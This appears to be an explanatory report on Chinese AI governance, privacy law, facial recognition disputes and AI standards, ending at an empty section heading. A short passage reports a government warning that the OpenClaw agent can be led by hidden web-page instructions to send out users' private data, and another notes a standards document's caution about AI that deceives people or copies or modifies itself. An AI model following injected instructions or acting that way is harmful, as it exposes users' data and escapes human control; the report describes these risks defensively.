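# Chinese positions on AI governance, superintelligence and autonomous weapons

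## Who speaks for China on AI, and what counts as a Chinese position?

The People's Republic of China and the United States are the two countries whose companies and laboratories build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Chinese government has issued binding rules on AI since 2021, negotiates over AI at the United Nations and wants AI for its armed forces. Party leaders, regulators, diplomats, engineers who write technical standards, professors, company founders and military officers talk about AI in public. They do not always agree, and most of them cannot commit the state. A position is China's in the strict sense only when the state takes it officially, for instance by passing a law or voting in a UN body. Any other position belongs to the ministry, institute, company or person that stated it.

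Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all of them, though the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack human targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. Governments debate LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

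### The 2017 plan

National AI policy starts with the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The English text is *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a translation project hosted at Stanford University. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced levels abroad by 2020, some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. It also planned to have ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a legal system for AI and a capacity for "security assessment and control" by 2025, and more comprehensive regulation by 2030.

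Most of the plan concerns growth, but it also covers control and military use. The State Council wanted AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". It named employment as the near-term worry and social ethics as the long-term one, and listed "robot alienation" among the problems to study with other countries. As part of military-civilian integration, it also called for AI to support command decisions, "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and defence equipment, and for civilian laboratories and the defence industry to share technology with each other. Officials who promote AI safety and officials who buy AI for the army can therefore both cite the plan in support of their work.

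The State Council assigned a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry it out, with an expert committee to advise on strategy. Other ministries wrote their own follow-ups. The industry ministry's three-year action plan, available in DigiChina's *Translation*, came out less than five months later.

### Who decides what

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party ranks above every other body, and Xi Jinping ranks above the rest of the leadership. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued that Xi mostly does not make AI policy himself, though many outsiders conclude that he does. Xi sets the direction and nobody contradicts him, but Sheehan could trace many provisions back to academics and think tanks. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but had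 not done so for the AI rules. Xi has since shown more personal interest. In July 2026 he attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to Wagner and Lindblad in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws, and the State Council issues administrative regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of data and online AI services, wrote the first binding AI rules without either body's involvement. According to Sheehan, the CAC first gets an issue approved by the Party's Central Committee, then drafts the rule with experts borrowed from other ministries' institutes, and finally has those ministries co-sign it so that they help enforce it. The industry and police ministries co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms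 and deepfakes. The science ministry, which is stronger on research and ethics, signed neither. Security agencies also issue warnings. In 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, and *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the phrase passed a million views on one social network.

The foreign ministry speaks to other governments, and its arms control department handles autonomous weapons. About a dozen Party and state bodies issued the documents on Sheehan's list of notable AI governance documents from 2017 to 2023. The foreign ministry is not among them, and neither is any military body, though Sheehan was not looking for military documents. So the diplomats who explain China's view of AI abroad are mostly not the officials who write the rules for Chinese companies.

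The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the State Council. However, Article 77 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) allows the premier and the commission's chair to sign defence regulations together. PLA writers have their own literature on AI in war, and a CAC rule on chatbots for the public has no bearing on it.

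Lower-level bodies do much of the detailed work. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, turns the CAC's general demands into specific tests. The drafters of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, several universities, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry, so it is hard to separate the state's position from the companies' in the text. The industry ministry, which promotes the AI industry, also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that studies and tests AI systems. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes CAICT's invitation to Chinese companies to sign up for assessments.

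### Which statements carry weight

China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) sorts Chinese law into four levels. The constitution comes first and laws second. Administrative regulations, judicial interpretations and military regulations share the third level, and ministry rules and local rules share the fourth. The CAC's AI measures are ministry rules, so the texts that have done most to change how Chinese AI companies work have the lowest legal rank, while a more prominent document may impose no specific requirements.

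Chinese standards can carry regulatory weight even when they are voluntary. Article 2 of LexisNexis' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017) requires companies to follow mandatory standards, while the state merely "encourages" the use of recommended ones. But a company must file a generative AI model with the CAC before launching it to the public, and TC260 wrote its voluntary 2024 requirements partly to help officials judge those filings. A company that ignores them therefore risks delaying its launch.

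A document's political authority is separate from its legal force. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng put the documents of the Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting held in July 2024, among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think. The plenum's resolution proposed oversight systems for AI safety. It does not bind companies as a CAC rule does, but every ministry has to show that it is acting on it.

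| Kind of statement | Who issues it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding throughout the country |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws |
| Ministry rule | CAC, usually with co-signing ministries | Binding on companies; most specific AI duties are here |
| Mandatory standard | State standards bodies | Companies must comply |
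| Recommended standard or technical document | TC260 and similar committees | Voluntary on paper; regulators may judge filings by it |
| Party resolution or leader's speech | Central Committee, Xi, premier | No direct duty for companies; steers every ministry |
| Diplomatic position paper | Foreign ministry | China's official line abroad; no duty at home |
| Institute report | CAICT and similar bodies | Nothing, though officials probably read it |
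| Expert statement or personal signature | The individual | The signer only |

The weight of the statement that humans must keep control of AI depends on who makes it. Xi came close to it in a 2018 speech, when he said that China must keep AI "controllable". Nobody in the system can openly reject that, but it sets no standard that anyone could be tested against. In 2021 an expert committee connected to the science ministry made human control an ethical norm, again as high-level guidance. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) records the statement from Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, from Premier Li Qiang at Davos in January 2024, and from Foreign Minister Wang Yi during that year's legislative session. When a premier or a foreign minister says it, it is China's position and other governments can quote it back to Beijing, but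 it still doesn't oblige Chinese laboratories to do anything.

TC260 came closer to imposing a duty in February 2024, when it told providers in a document to exercise caution toward AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. But it attached no concrete test, as Ng pointed out. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority, and left the long-term risks out of the first draft. It returned to them in its AI Safety Governance Framework later that year. Ng also noted that regulators could add checks for frontier dangers, such as help with biological weapons, to the self-assessment that companies already file. Adding a test of human control to that self-assessment would affect companies more than any of the speeches.

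A professor who signs an open letter containing the same sentence is expressing a personal view. One state-affiliated institute accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked the risk as only a medium-to-low priority because it looked unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. A PLA officer who talks about human control more likely means a commander's authority over a weapon than anyone's ability to shut down a rogue model.

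### How ideas travel from experts to officials

Sheehan pictures the process as a funnel with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which experts and lobbyists argue, and the bureaucracy that writes the rule. Issues move back and forth between the layers. For example, face-swap videos caught the public's attention, and between 2017 and 2020 concern about deepfakes moved through the bureaucracy while regulators, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), had policy analysts and technical bodies work on possible rules. Tencent popularised a blander name for the technology, "deep synthesis", which the CAC used in the final rule of November 2022. Outsiders also shaped the rule on recommendation algorithms. That rule originated in the Party's fear that news feeds were taking over its power to set the agenda, but it came to include protections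 for delivery workers because journalists and academics had documented how algorithms set dangerous schedules.

Article 57 of the Legislation Law also gives experts a formal role, allowing drafters to invite specialists to take part or to hand the drafting of a technical law to a research institution. One expert can hold several roles. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, is on TC260's list of drafters, led one of two expert drafts of a national AI law, and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Sheehan names her as a notable voice in the AI debate. Her opinions are not the state's, but they are a fair guide to what officials are considering.

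This kind of influence does not guarantee a result. The State Council announced work on an AI law in June 2023, but a senior legislative official later suggested a preference for existing rules and local trials. The press was still reporting on expert drafts in October 2026.

Limits on public debate also reduce how much anyone can learn from it. Few experts will argue against the Party's ideology, and the permitted range of views on a subject like Taiwan is extremely narrow. Sheehan found debate on AI regulation unusually open by comparison, perhaps because the subject is technical and new, and no ministry has decades of interests to defend. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rule would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate"; scholars and companies objected in public, and the final version was much less restrictive. Officials also eased the 2026 rule on AI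 companions, dropping demands that industry would have struggled to meet, as Concordia AI reported in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

State funding, like censorship, encourages scholars to support the official line. In the 2017 plan the State Council promised public funding for AI research and support for think tanks, and under the heading "public opinion guidance" it wanted the media to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society". Praise for the official line from a scholar at a state-funded institute is therefore weak evidence of what the scholar believes. Silence is even weaker evidence, since the scholar may be indifferent, cautious or advising in private. Open disagreement is better evidence, because the speaker takes a risk by voicing it.

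### Anquan, and what translation does to it

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (against accidents) and "security" (against enemies and disorder). Translators have to choose one, so English titles can mislead readers about what a document covers. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a CAICT white paper has "AI Security" in its title, but the section on what the term implies discusses Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, which most English readers would associate with safety. TC260 gave its 2024 requirements an English title with the word "security", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed it to "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

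Names can also differ between languages. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In its Chinese name, "development" comes before "safety".

*Anquan* also has a political side, and interpreters disagree sharply about how much weight to give it. In December 2024 leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing to standards released in March 2025 that require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions across 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies behind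 the pledge had helped with those standards. This is good evidence that the companies know what *anquan* means to the CAC, but not that they meant only that when they signed. Neither reading is baseless. TC260's 2024 requirements contain both meanings, but they give far more space to political control, with page after page on illegal content and a single sentence on AI that deceives people or copies itself.

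### Who explains China in English

Most English-language accounts of Chinese positions come from a small group of people, nearly all of whom have a stake in the subject. Concordia AI is the most detailed source on Chinese AI safety and also a participant in it. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* lists her work on Concordia's dealings with the UN, the AI summits and unofficial dialogues. The organisation has briefed Google DeepMind, hosts a safety forum at the Shanghai conference and runs its own tests of AI models. It wants international cooperation to succeed and has to operate in Beijing, so there is reason to expect a friendly account. Still, it publishes findings that do not help its cause, such as the institute's low ranking of loss of control, and its summaries of documents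 are more dependable than its judgements of their importance. Ng and Singer both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the same few people interpret China and help write the international summary of the science.

American security think tanks lean the other way. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats Chinese AI as a threat and holds that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The Party can override a company when it chooses, as Xi did when he stopped Ant Group's stock market listing. But the phrase fits poorly with Sheehan's evidence about ordinary rule-making, which includes rival ministries, successful lobbying and companies having to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Yaqiu Wang, in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026)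 for the Jamestown Foundation, starts from human rights and looks for information control, which is widespread.

State media are reliable sources for official texts and for what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), a China Daily report on a Washington seminar, focused mainly on the need for shared governance.

Concordia AI deliberately leaves lethal autonomous weapons systems out of its reports, so foreigners learn about China's position on these weapons mostly from arms control specialists, military analysts and campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots. The campaign groups want a treaty and judge each government by how much it helps to get one.

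## What do Chinese officials, scholars and companies want on privacy?

China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), took effect on 1 November 2021. It binds companies and, on paper, the police. The CAC has since based its AI rules on the law, mostly to make companies collect less data and protect what they collect. Legal scholars who campaigned against compulsory face scans also wanted companies to do this, but the best known of them, Lao Dongyan, was more afraid of the authorities than of any company.

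### How the Personal Information Protection Law works

The PIPL outranks the CAC's measures on AI because the legislature's Standing Committee passed it. Article 1 sets two aims that can conflict, protecting people's rights over their information and promoting its "rational use" (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). The duties fall on the "handler", meaning any organisation or person that decides for itself why and how to handle information about identifiable people. A foreign company counts as a handler if it sells to people in China or analyses their behaviour. The law does not cover anonymised information.

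Every handler of personal data needs a legal basis under the PIPL, and consent is one of seven. A handler can also use data when it needs the data for a contract or staff management, to meet a statutory duty, or to respond to an emergency that threatens health, life or property; when it is reporting news in the public interest; when the information is already lawfully public; and in other cases set out in laws and administrative regulations. European law also lets a company rely on its own "legitimate interests", but the PIPL does not, so a Chinese company without a contract or legal duty that requires the data usually needs consent.

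Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit. People can withdraw it, and a company may not turn away a customer who refuses unless it needs the data to provide the service. A handler needs "separate consent" to pass data to another handler, publish it or send it abroad. This means the person must agree to that particular use rather than to a long list of terms.

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for handling sensitive information, which it defines as information that could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property if it leaked. Its examples include biometrics, religious belief, health, bank accounts, movements and anything about a child under 14. The handler must have a specific purpose and a real need, and must assess the likely effect on people before starting.

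Article 24 requires companies to keep automated decisions transparent and fair. They may not use such decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, and they must offer an alternative to personalised feeds and advertising. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made by automation alone.

A company that wants to send personal information abroad has three main routes: a security assessment by the CAC, certification by a specialist body, or a standard contract with the foreign recipient. Operators of critical infrastructure, and handlers with very large amounts of data, must store personal information in China and pass the assessment before exporting any of it. Regulators have kept adjusting the system. Barbara Li (2026), a lawyer at Reed Smith, listed cross-border transfers and simpler compliance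 for small handlers among the changes in summer 2026.

For an ordinary violation, regulators can order a correction and confiscate the proceeds, then fine a company up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to comply. In serious cases, the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and regulators can also fine managers up to 1 million yuan and ban them from senior posts. If someone sues over harm, the data handler must prove that it was not at fault. Prosecutors can also sue on behalf of many people.

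The law has a separate section on state organs. They may handle personal information only as far as their duties require, and only under powers and procedures set by laws or administrative regulations. They do not need consent when carrying out a statutory duty, and they need not notify people if doing so would impede the work. If a state organ breaks the rules, a higher office or a regulator orders it to correct the violation and the responsible staff face sanctions, but the law sets no fines for state organs.

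### How the law reaches AI

Article 62 of the PIPL tells the CAC to coordinate special rules for facial recognition and AI. Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were already in force when the CAC and six other agencies issued the generative AI measures in July 2023. Article 7 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA's English text) requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and, if the data contains personal information, to have consent or another legal basis. The PIPL permits reasonable use of information that people have already made public, unless they object or the use affects them greatly, so a developer that trains on public web pages can at least argue that it doesn't need consent.

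Chatbot providers also have duties over what users type. They may not collect more data than they need, or illegally keep or share conversations that could identify a user, and they must answer users' requests to see or delete their data. But if users do something illegal with the service, Article 14 requires providers to act against them, keep the records and report to the authorities. The rules therefore protect users' privacy from the company and its business partners much more than from the state.

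The CAC and the police ministry issued the facial recognition rules of June 2025. *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released* (Wang, 2025) reports that a CAC official explained that the technology was closely tied to the security of facial data and had drawn wide public attention. The full text, in CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), bars organisations from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would work. Organisations must normally keep the data inside the scanning device, and must register with the authorities within 30 working days once they hold the facial data of 100,000 people. The rules also ban facial recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets.

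Article 2 exempts research and the training of algorithms from the specific safeguards, including storage of face data on the device, even though training probably needs more faces than any other activity. CSET's translators called the exemption a loophole that allows apparently unrestricted use. That slightly overstates it, because the PIPL still applies to any company that collects faces for training.

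The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover what officials call human-like interaction services, such as AI companions. They apply to AI that imitates a human personality and offers the public sustained emotional interaction, according to the CAC announcement reported in Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). Under Article 16, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must encrypt conversations, let users copy and delete them, and share them with third parties only with explicit consent or where the law provides for it. Providers also need separate consent to train models on sensitive information from those conversations.

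The December 2025 draft would have required providers to get separate consent before training on users' interaction data in general, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The final version requires it only for the sensitive part of that data. Providers must now separate sensitive passages from the rest of a chat, which is probably difficult when people use the product to talk about their health and love lives.

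The same rules also require providers to watch users closely. Providers have to identify minors, notice extreme emotions, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone seems likely to commit suicide. Parents can read summaries of how a child uses the service. These measures may well save lives, but they require companies to analyse intimate conversations. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a journal article on regulating these services more precisely, the law scholars Dong and Wang (2026) propose adding mental state to the criteria for identifying vulnerable users. That might protect lonely adults whom the current categories of minors and the elderly miss, but it would also lead companies to collect more mental health information, which is especially sensitive.

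The maximum fine specific to these rules is 200,000 yuan, which would be a trivial amount for a large company. Providers face greater risks from the PIPL's penalties, which apply when a violation also breaks that law, and from an order to stop the service.

### A residential compound that requires face scans

In March 2020 Lao, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found posters in the lifts of her residential compound announcing that residents had to download an app and submit facial data for a new entry system. She sent the property managers and the neighbourhood committee a legal opinion, and officials invited her to a meeting. According to TechNode (2020), which translated a profile of her from the magazine *Renwu*, many residents had already submitted their data by then, but nobody had decided where to keep it. The managers offered her a choice of storing it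 on their own local network, at a local government service centre or with the police. In the end the local office agreed to let people who objected use a key card, an identity registration or a phone app.

Lao won that by persuasion, before the PIPL existed. A manager who put up the same posters today would have to take several steps first:

- show a specific purpose and a sufficient need for face scans, and write an assessment of their effect on residents;
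- tell residents who is collecting the data, why, how long it will stay on file and how to exercise their rights;
- get each resident's separate consent, and a parent's consent for a child under 14;
- keep the scans in the device at the gate, unless residents separately agree to let them leave it.

A resident can refuse to enter by face scan. The manager must then provide an alternative that is "reasonable, convenient, and fast", so a side gate that opens for one hour a day would not qualify. A resident who has already agreed to face scans can withdraw consent and have the scan deleted. If the manager refuses, the resident can complain to the CAC's local office or sue. Residents cannot stop their neighbours from using face scans, since the rule only forbids making them the sole way in.

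If the gate counts as a public place, the camera must also be necessary for public security and have a clear sign. The manager may not use the images for any other purpose, such as selling them to an advertiser, without separate consent.

Police investigating a burglary might ask for a week of scans from the gate. If they need the data to carry out a statutory duty, they do not need consent, and they can delay or withhold notice if telling residents would impede the investigation. A resident's right to a key card does not protect scans that the device already holds. The restriction to public security, which kept the advertiser out, does not stop the police, because public security is their job. They do need a power from a law or an administrative regulation, and they may not take more than the duty requires. But the PIPL does not require them to get a judge's approval first, and if they take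 a year of scans instead of a week, their own superior or a regulator orders the correction.

This is still narrower than what the managers proposed to Lao. They offered to have the police store every resident's face data, even though no investigation was under way. A manager who did that now would need residents' separate consent or a specific legal provision.

### Lao Dongyan and Guo Bing

Lao had already written against facial recognition in October 2019, when the Beijing subway planned to use it to sort passengers for security checks. *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology* (Lao, 2019) argued that the checks reversed the presumption of innocence by treating every passenger as a danger. The subway had held a hearing before changing its fares, but planned none before collecting facial data. Nobody had published the criteria for sorting passengers, so nobody could check them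 for discrimination or contest the result. Lao doubted that face scans would speed up the queues, and thought that faster queues wouldn't be enough to justify them.

Lao also replied to people who see no danger if they have done nothing wrong, saying that she did not want to become a "transparent" person. People who think they are too unimportant for anyone to look at closely are betting, she wrote, that whoever controls the data is an angel. In her view, leaving the data with a company does not keep it from the state, because the government also controls whatever data companies control. At a lecture on the technology, a woman from the media industry told her that she feared companies more than the police. Lao said that she felt the opposite, because misuse by a company would at most cost her some money, while misuse by a public authority could make her lose her reputation, job, freedom or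 life.

Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park in April 2019 and agreed to enter by fingerprint. In October the park switched to face scans and told passholders to register. Guo sued that month, and Chinese media widely described the case as the country's first lawsuit over facial recognition.

Both courts accepted that collecting fingerprints to speed up entry was lawful and necessary if visitors agreed to it, according to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021). On 20 November 2020 the trial court ordered the park to delete Guo's photograph, because he had never agreed to facial recognition, and to pay him a little over 1,000 yuan. On 9 April 2021 the appeal court also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints, since it no longer used them. State media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial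 recognition", but Shen pointed out in *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end* (2021) that the court had not examined whether the park could go on refusing entry to visitors who refused facial recognition.

Guo had wanted the judges to strike down that refusal. In an interview, Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, he complained that he and the park had both told the court he consented to face scans, and that only the court denied it. By finding no consent, the judges avoided deciding whether the scans were justified. Guo suspected that they were worried about the consequences for other businesses. He called a verdict that only ordered his data deleted "a waste of paper".

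The 2025 rules gave visitors most of what Guo had asked the court for, since a park that can check a card or a fingerprint may no longer insist on a face scan. Guo probably deserves some credit, because he had also submitted a proposal on biometric data while the PIPL was being drafted, and his case put the subject in the national news. But he had asked the state to restrain a business, whereas Lao had asked the legislature to review a security measure. Many officials also already agreed with Guo. Officials in Nanjing ordered property sales offices to remove their face scanners in late 2020, and in March 2021 prosecutors in Jiangmen sued residential compounds over the same technology.

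### What companies want

Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, told a forum in Beijing in March 2018 that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and often willing to trade it for convenience, safety or efficiency. Chinese internet users responded angrily. Many outsiders shared Li's assumption. Chen and Qu noted this general belief in *As facial recognition tech races ahead of regulation, Chinese residents grow nervous*, but found residents increasingly voicing concern.

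He was partly right. Surveys cited by Sixth Tone suggested that most people in China agreed that face scans were quicker and more effective than older checks. But people who accept a scanner at a station haven't necessarily agreed to whatever happens to their data afterwards, and they had reason to worry about that. One estate agent allegedly stole more than 10 million yuan by scanning homeowners' faces to open their accounts on a government property app. Criminals were selling a person's details with a video of their face for about 100 yuan. Customers at Guo's park also couldn't refuse the scan, which makes it hard to call the arrangement a trade.

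Few companies would now want to repeat Li's argument in those words. Lao learned at the 2019 lecture that some facial recognition companies kept a low profile so that the technology could spread without becoming a public issue. The safari park told the media that visitors had a choice, but staff first told a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer that face scans were compulsory, and relented only when the reporter asked again.

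Companies' wishes are easier to see in the changes made to draft rules. They objected to the 2023 draft on generative AI, and officials loosened it. The final rules on AI companions let companies train on ordinary chat without the separate consent that the draft would have required. It is unclear whether companies asked for that change, but they stood to gain from it because conversations are valuable training data.

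The regulators want companies to collect less data, but they don't want fewer identity checks. The 2025 rules encourage organisations to verify faces through the national population database and the state's online identity service, so that fewer of them need to store face data themselves. This is sensible if the main danger is careless handling of the data by, for example, a property manager. Anyone who shares Lao's fears has reason to object, because the approach gives the state a larger part in everyday identity checks.

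### OpenClaw and leaks that nobody intended

Consent protects users less when software acts for them, as OpenClaw does. Such an agent reads web pages and messages and then takes actions, often with access to the user's files and accounts. In February 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of fairly high security risks in some versions of OpenClaw.

CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, followed in mid-March with a warning about data leaks. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the warning covered what security researchers call prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and OpenClaw may follow them as if they came from its user and send out private data. CNCERT also warned of malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and the agent misunderstanding what its user wants. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the warning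 more than 100,000 times. The Ministry of State Security's manual came a week later, but the newsletter cited it on the danger of misinformation, not leaks.

The PIPL fits such cases badly. It places duties on a handler who decides what to do with other people's information, and it exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home and lets it read a folder of friends' messages may therefore have no duties under the law, and an attacker who steals the messages will ignore its consent requirement. The authorities have turned to practical guidance instead. CNCERT wrote separate advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the software. The guide is one of many standards that turn privacy rules into working instructions.

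### Does the law restrain the state?

Critics say the PIPL restrains companies but not state surveillance. Sixth Tone, a state-owned outlet, wrote in 2021 that Chinese restrictions on facial recognition rarely applied to the public security apparatus. The PIPL passed a few months later and did little to change that. Police monitoring a street can cite their statutory duties as a legal basis, decide for themselves whether notifying people would impede their work, and answer to their own superiors for mistakes. The police ministry also helps write and enforce the facial recognition rules. The law's largest fine, 5% of revenue, has no equivalent for police bureaus.

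Lao's experience supports the critics. In May 2022 censors deleted her post against mass surveillance during the pandemic. Two days later she called on the highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the risks of big-data monitoring, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. A month before the Party congress that October, her account on the microblog Weibo, which had more than 400,000 followers, was suddenly empty. Stella Chen of the *South China Morning Post* could not find out how or why, and Lao would not comment. Guo, whose complaint was about a zoo, said he had not felt much pressure.

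Defenders of the law can reasonably reply that Article 33 explicitly applies the PIPL to state organs, and Article 34 forbids them to exceed their powers or take more data than they need. Officials had no such general duty before the law. Most governments let the police act without a suspect's consent, and the European Union's main privacy law leaves criminal investigations to a separate directive. The Chinese state has also limited public bodies in practice. From January 2021, a Tianjin regulation banned public institutions as well as companies from collecting facial and fingerprint data.

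The reply answers the claim that the law ignores the state, but not the more careful claim that nobody outside the state can enforce it. European police answer to independent data protection authorities and to courts that sometimes rule against the government. In China the enforcers are the CAC, the police ministry and other offices of the same state, and a scholar who complains too loudly about surveillance may lose her audience. Published cases of police units punished for excessive surveillance would be good evidence against the critics, but prosecutors' lawsuits against residential compounds are not, because nobody disputes that part of the law.

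### From personal data to digital sovereignty

Chinese diplomats talk mainly about surveillance by other countries. In September 2020 Wang Yi, the foreign minister, launched a Global Initiative on Data Security, a month after the United States expanded a campaign to keep Chinese companies out of its networks. The initiative called on governments not to conduct mass surveillance of other states, not to take data stored in another country without permission, and not to make their companies store overseas data at home. It also called on technology companies not to install backdoors in their products. It did not address how a government watches its own citizens.

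The PIPL also bars anyone in China from giving personal information stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. It lets the CAC cut off data to foreign organisations that harm Chinese citizens' rights or China's national security, and it lets China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it over data protection. These provisions give Chinese citizens some protection, but the government decides when to use them.

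By July 2026 the diplomats had extended the argument from data to technology. At the first full meeting of a new UN body on cybersecurity, the Chinese delegation submitted a position paper on "digital sovereignty", which builds on "cyber sovereignty", China's older principle that each state governs the internet within its own borders. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), every country has the right to choose its own path in AI and its own AI products and services, and nobody should coerce it into taking sides. The last point is most likely a response to American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology. The ministry's summary lists only rights that belong to countries and does not mention personal information.

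## What does China seek through technical standards for AI?

Governments that insist on their right to choose their own AI still need common technical standards if products from different countries are to work together. A standard is a detailed specification for building or testing something. Shipping containers, for example, stack on any ship because their makers follow the same dimensions. Chinese officials want a larger say in international standards, and Chinese companies want those standards to suit the products they already sell. Inside China, officials also check products against AI standards, which affects companies more directly.

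### The 2018 white paper and the first SC 42 meeting

In January 2018 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that issues national standards, published a white paper on AI standardisation. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), part of the industry ministry, led the work. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) found that most of the drafters came from the private sector. Contributors included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance; SenseTime and CloudWalk, which sell facial recognition; and the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. No major civil society group took part.

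The drafters saw standards as crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance". Much of the money in standards comes from patents, because anyone who builds to a standard that requires a patented technique owes the patent's owner a royalty. Ding and colleagues saw other motives. Good tests for facial recognition or service robots might prevent accidents that would turn the public against the technology. Officials also felt that Chinese representatives had missed their chance to help write the rules of the early internet, and did not want to miss it again with AI.

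The white paper has four ethical principles: human interests, liability, transparency, and the "consistency of rights and responsibilities". The last balances a company's duty to be open about its AI against its right to keep trade secrets. The white paper treats *anquan* and ethics as a single category that applies to every technical layer, from basic concepts to finished applications.

The drafters were franker about privacy. They thought the existing definition of consent did not go far enough, because AI can infer things about people that they never agreed to disclose, and they called for new rules on such inferences almost four years before the PIPL took effect. They also suggested changing how neural networks represent and compress data, so that platforms could exchange it without exposing anyone's private information.

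The white paper names 23 standards as urgent and lists 200 that committees had published, begun or proposed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) were already adopting 20 of the 200, 19 of them on biometrics.

ISO and the IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in October 2017. It held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, where CESI's vice president led a large Chinese delegation that presented the white paper. Members had fought over the secretariat, which guides the subcommittee's work. The American National Standards Institute won it, and Beijing hosted the meeting as a consolation of sorts. Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became chair, and a CESI official convened the study group on computational methods. Chinese media celebrated the convener's post as a gain in the country's "right to speak".

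SC 42's parent committee wanted it to cover social questions such as algorithmic bias as well as engineering. Ding and colleagues worried that technical bodies close to governments would then crowd out the independent groups that shape the debate in North America and Europe. The concern was fair, though it applies to any government that sends engineers to settle ethical questions. Chinese participants could put items on the agenda, but they had no majority among the 19 full member countries.

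### How officials and companies write a standard

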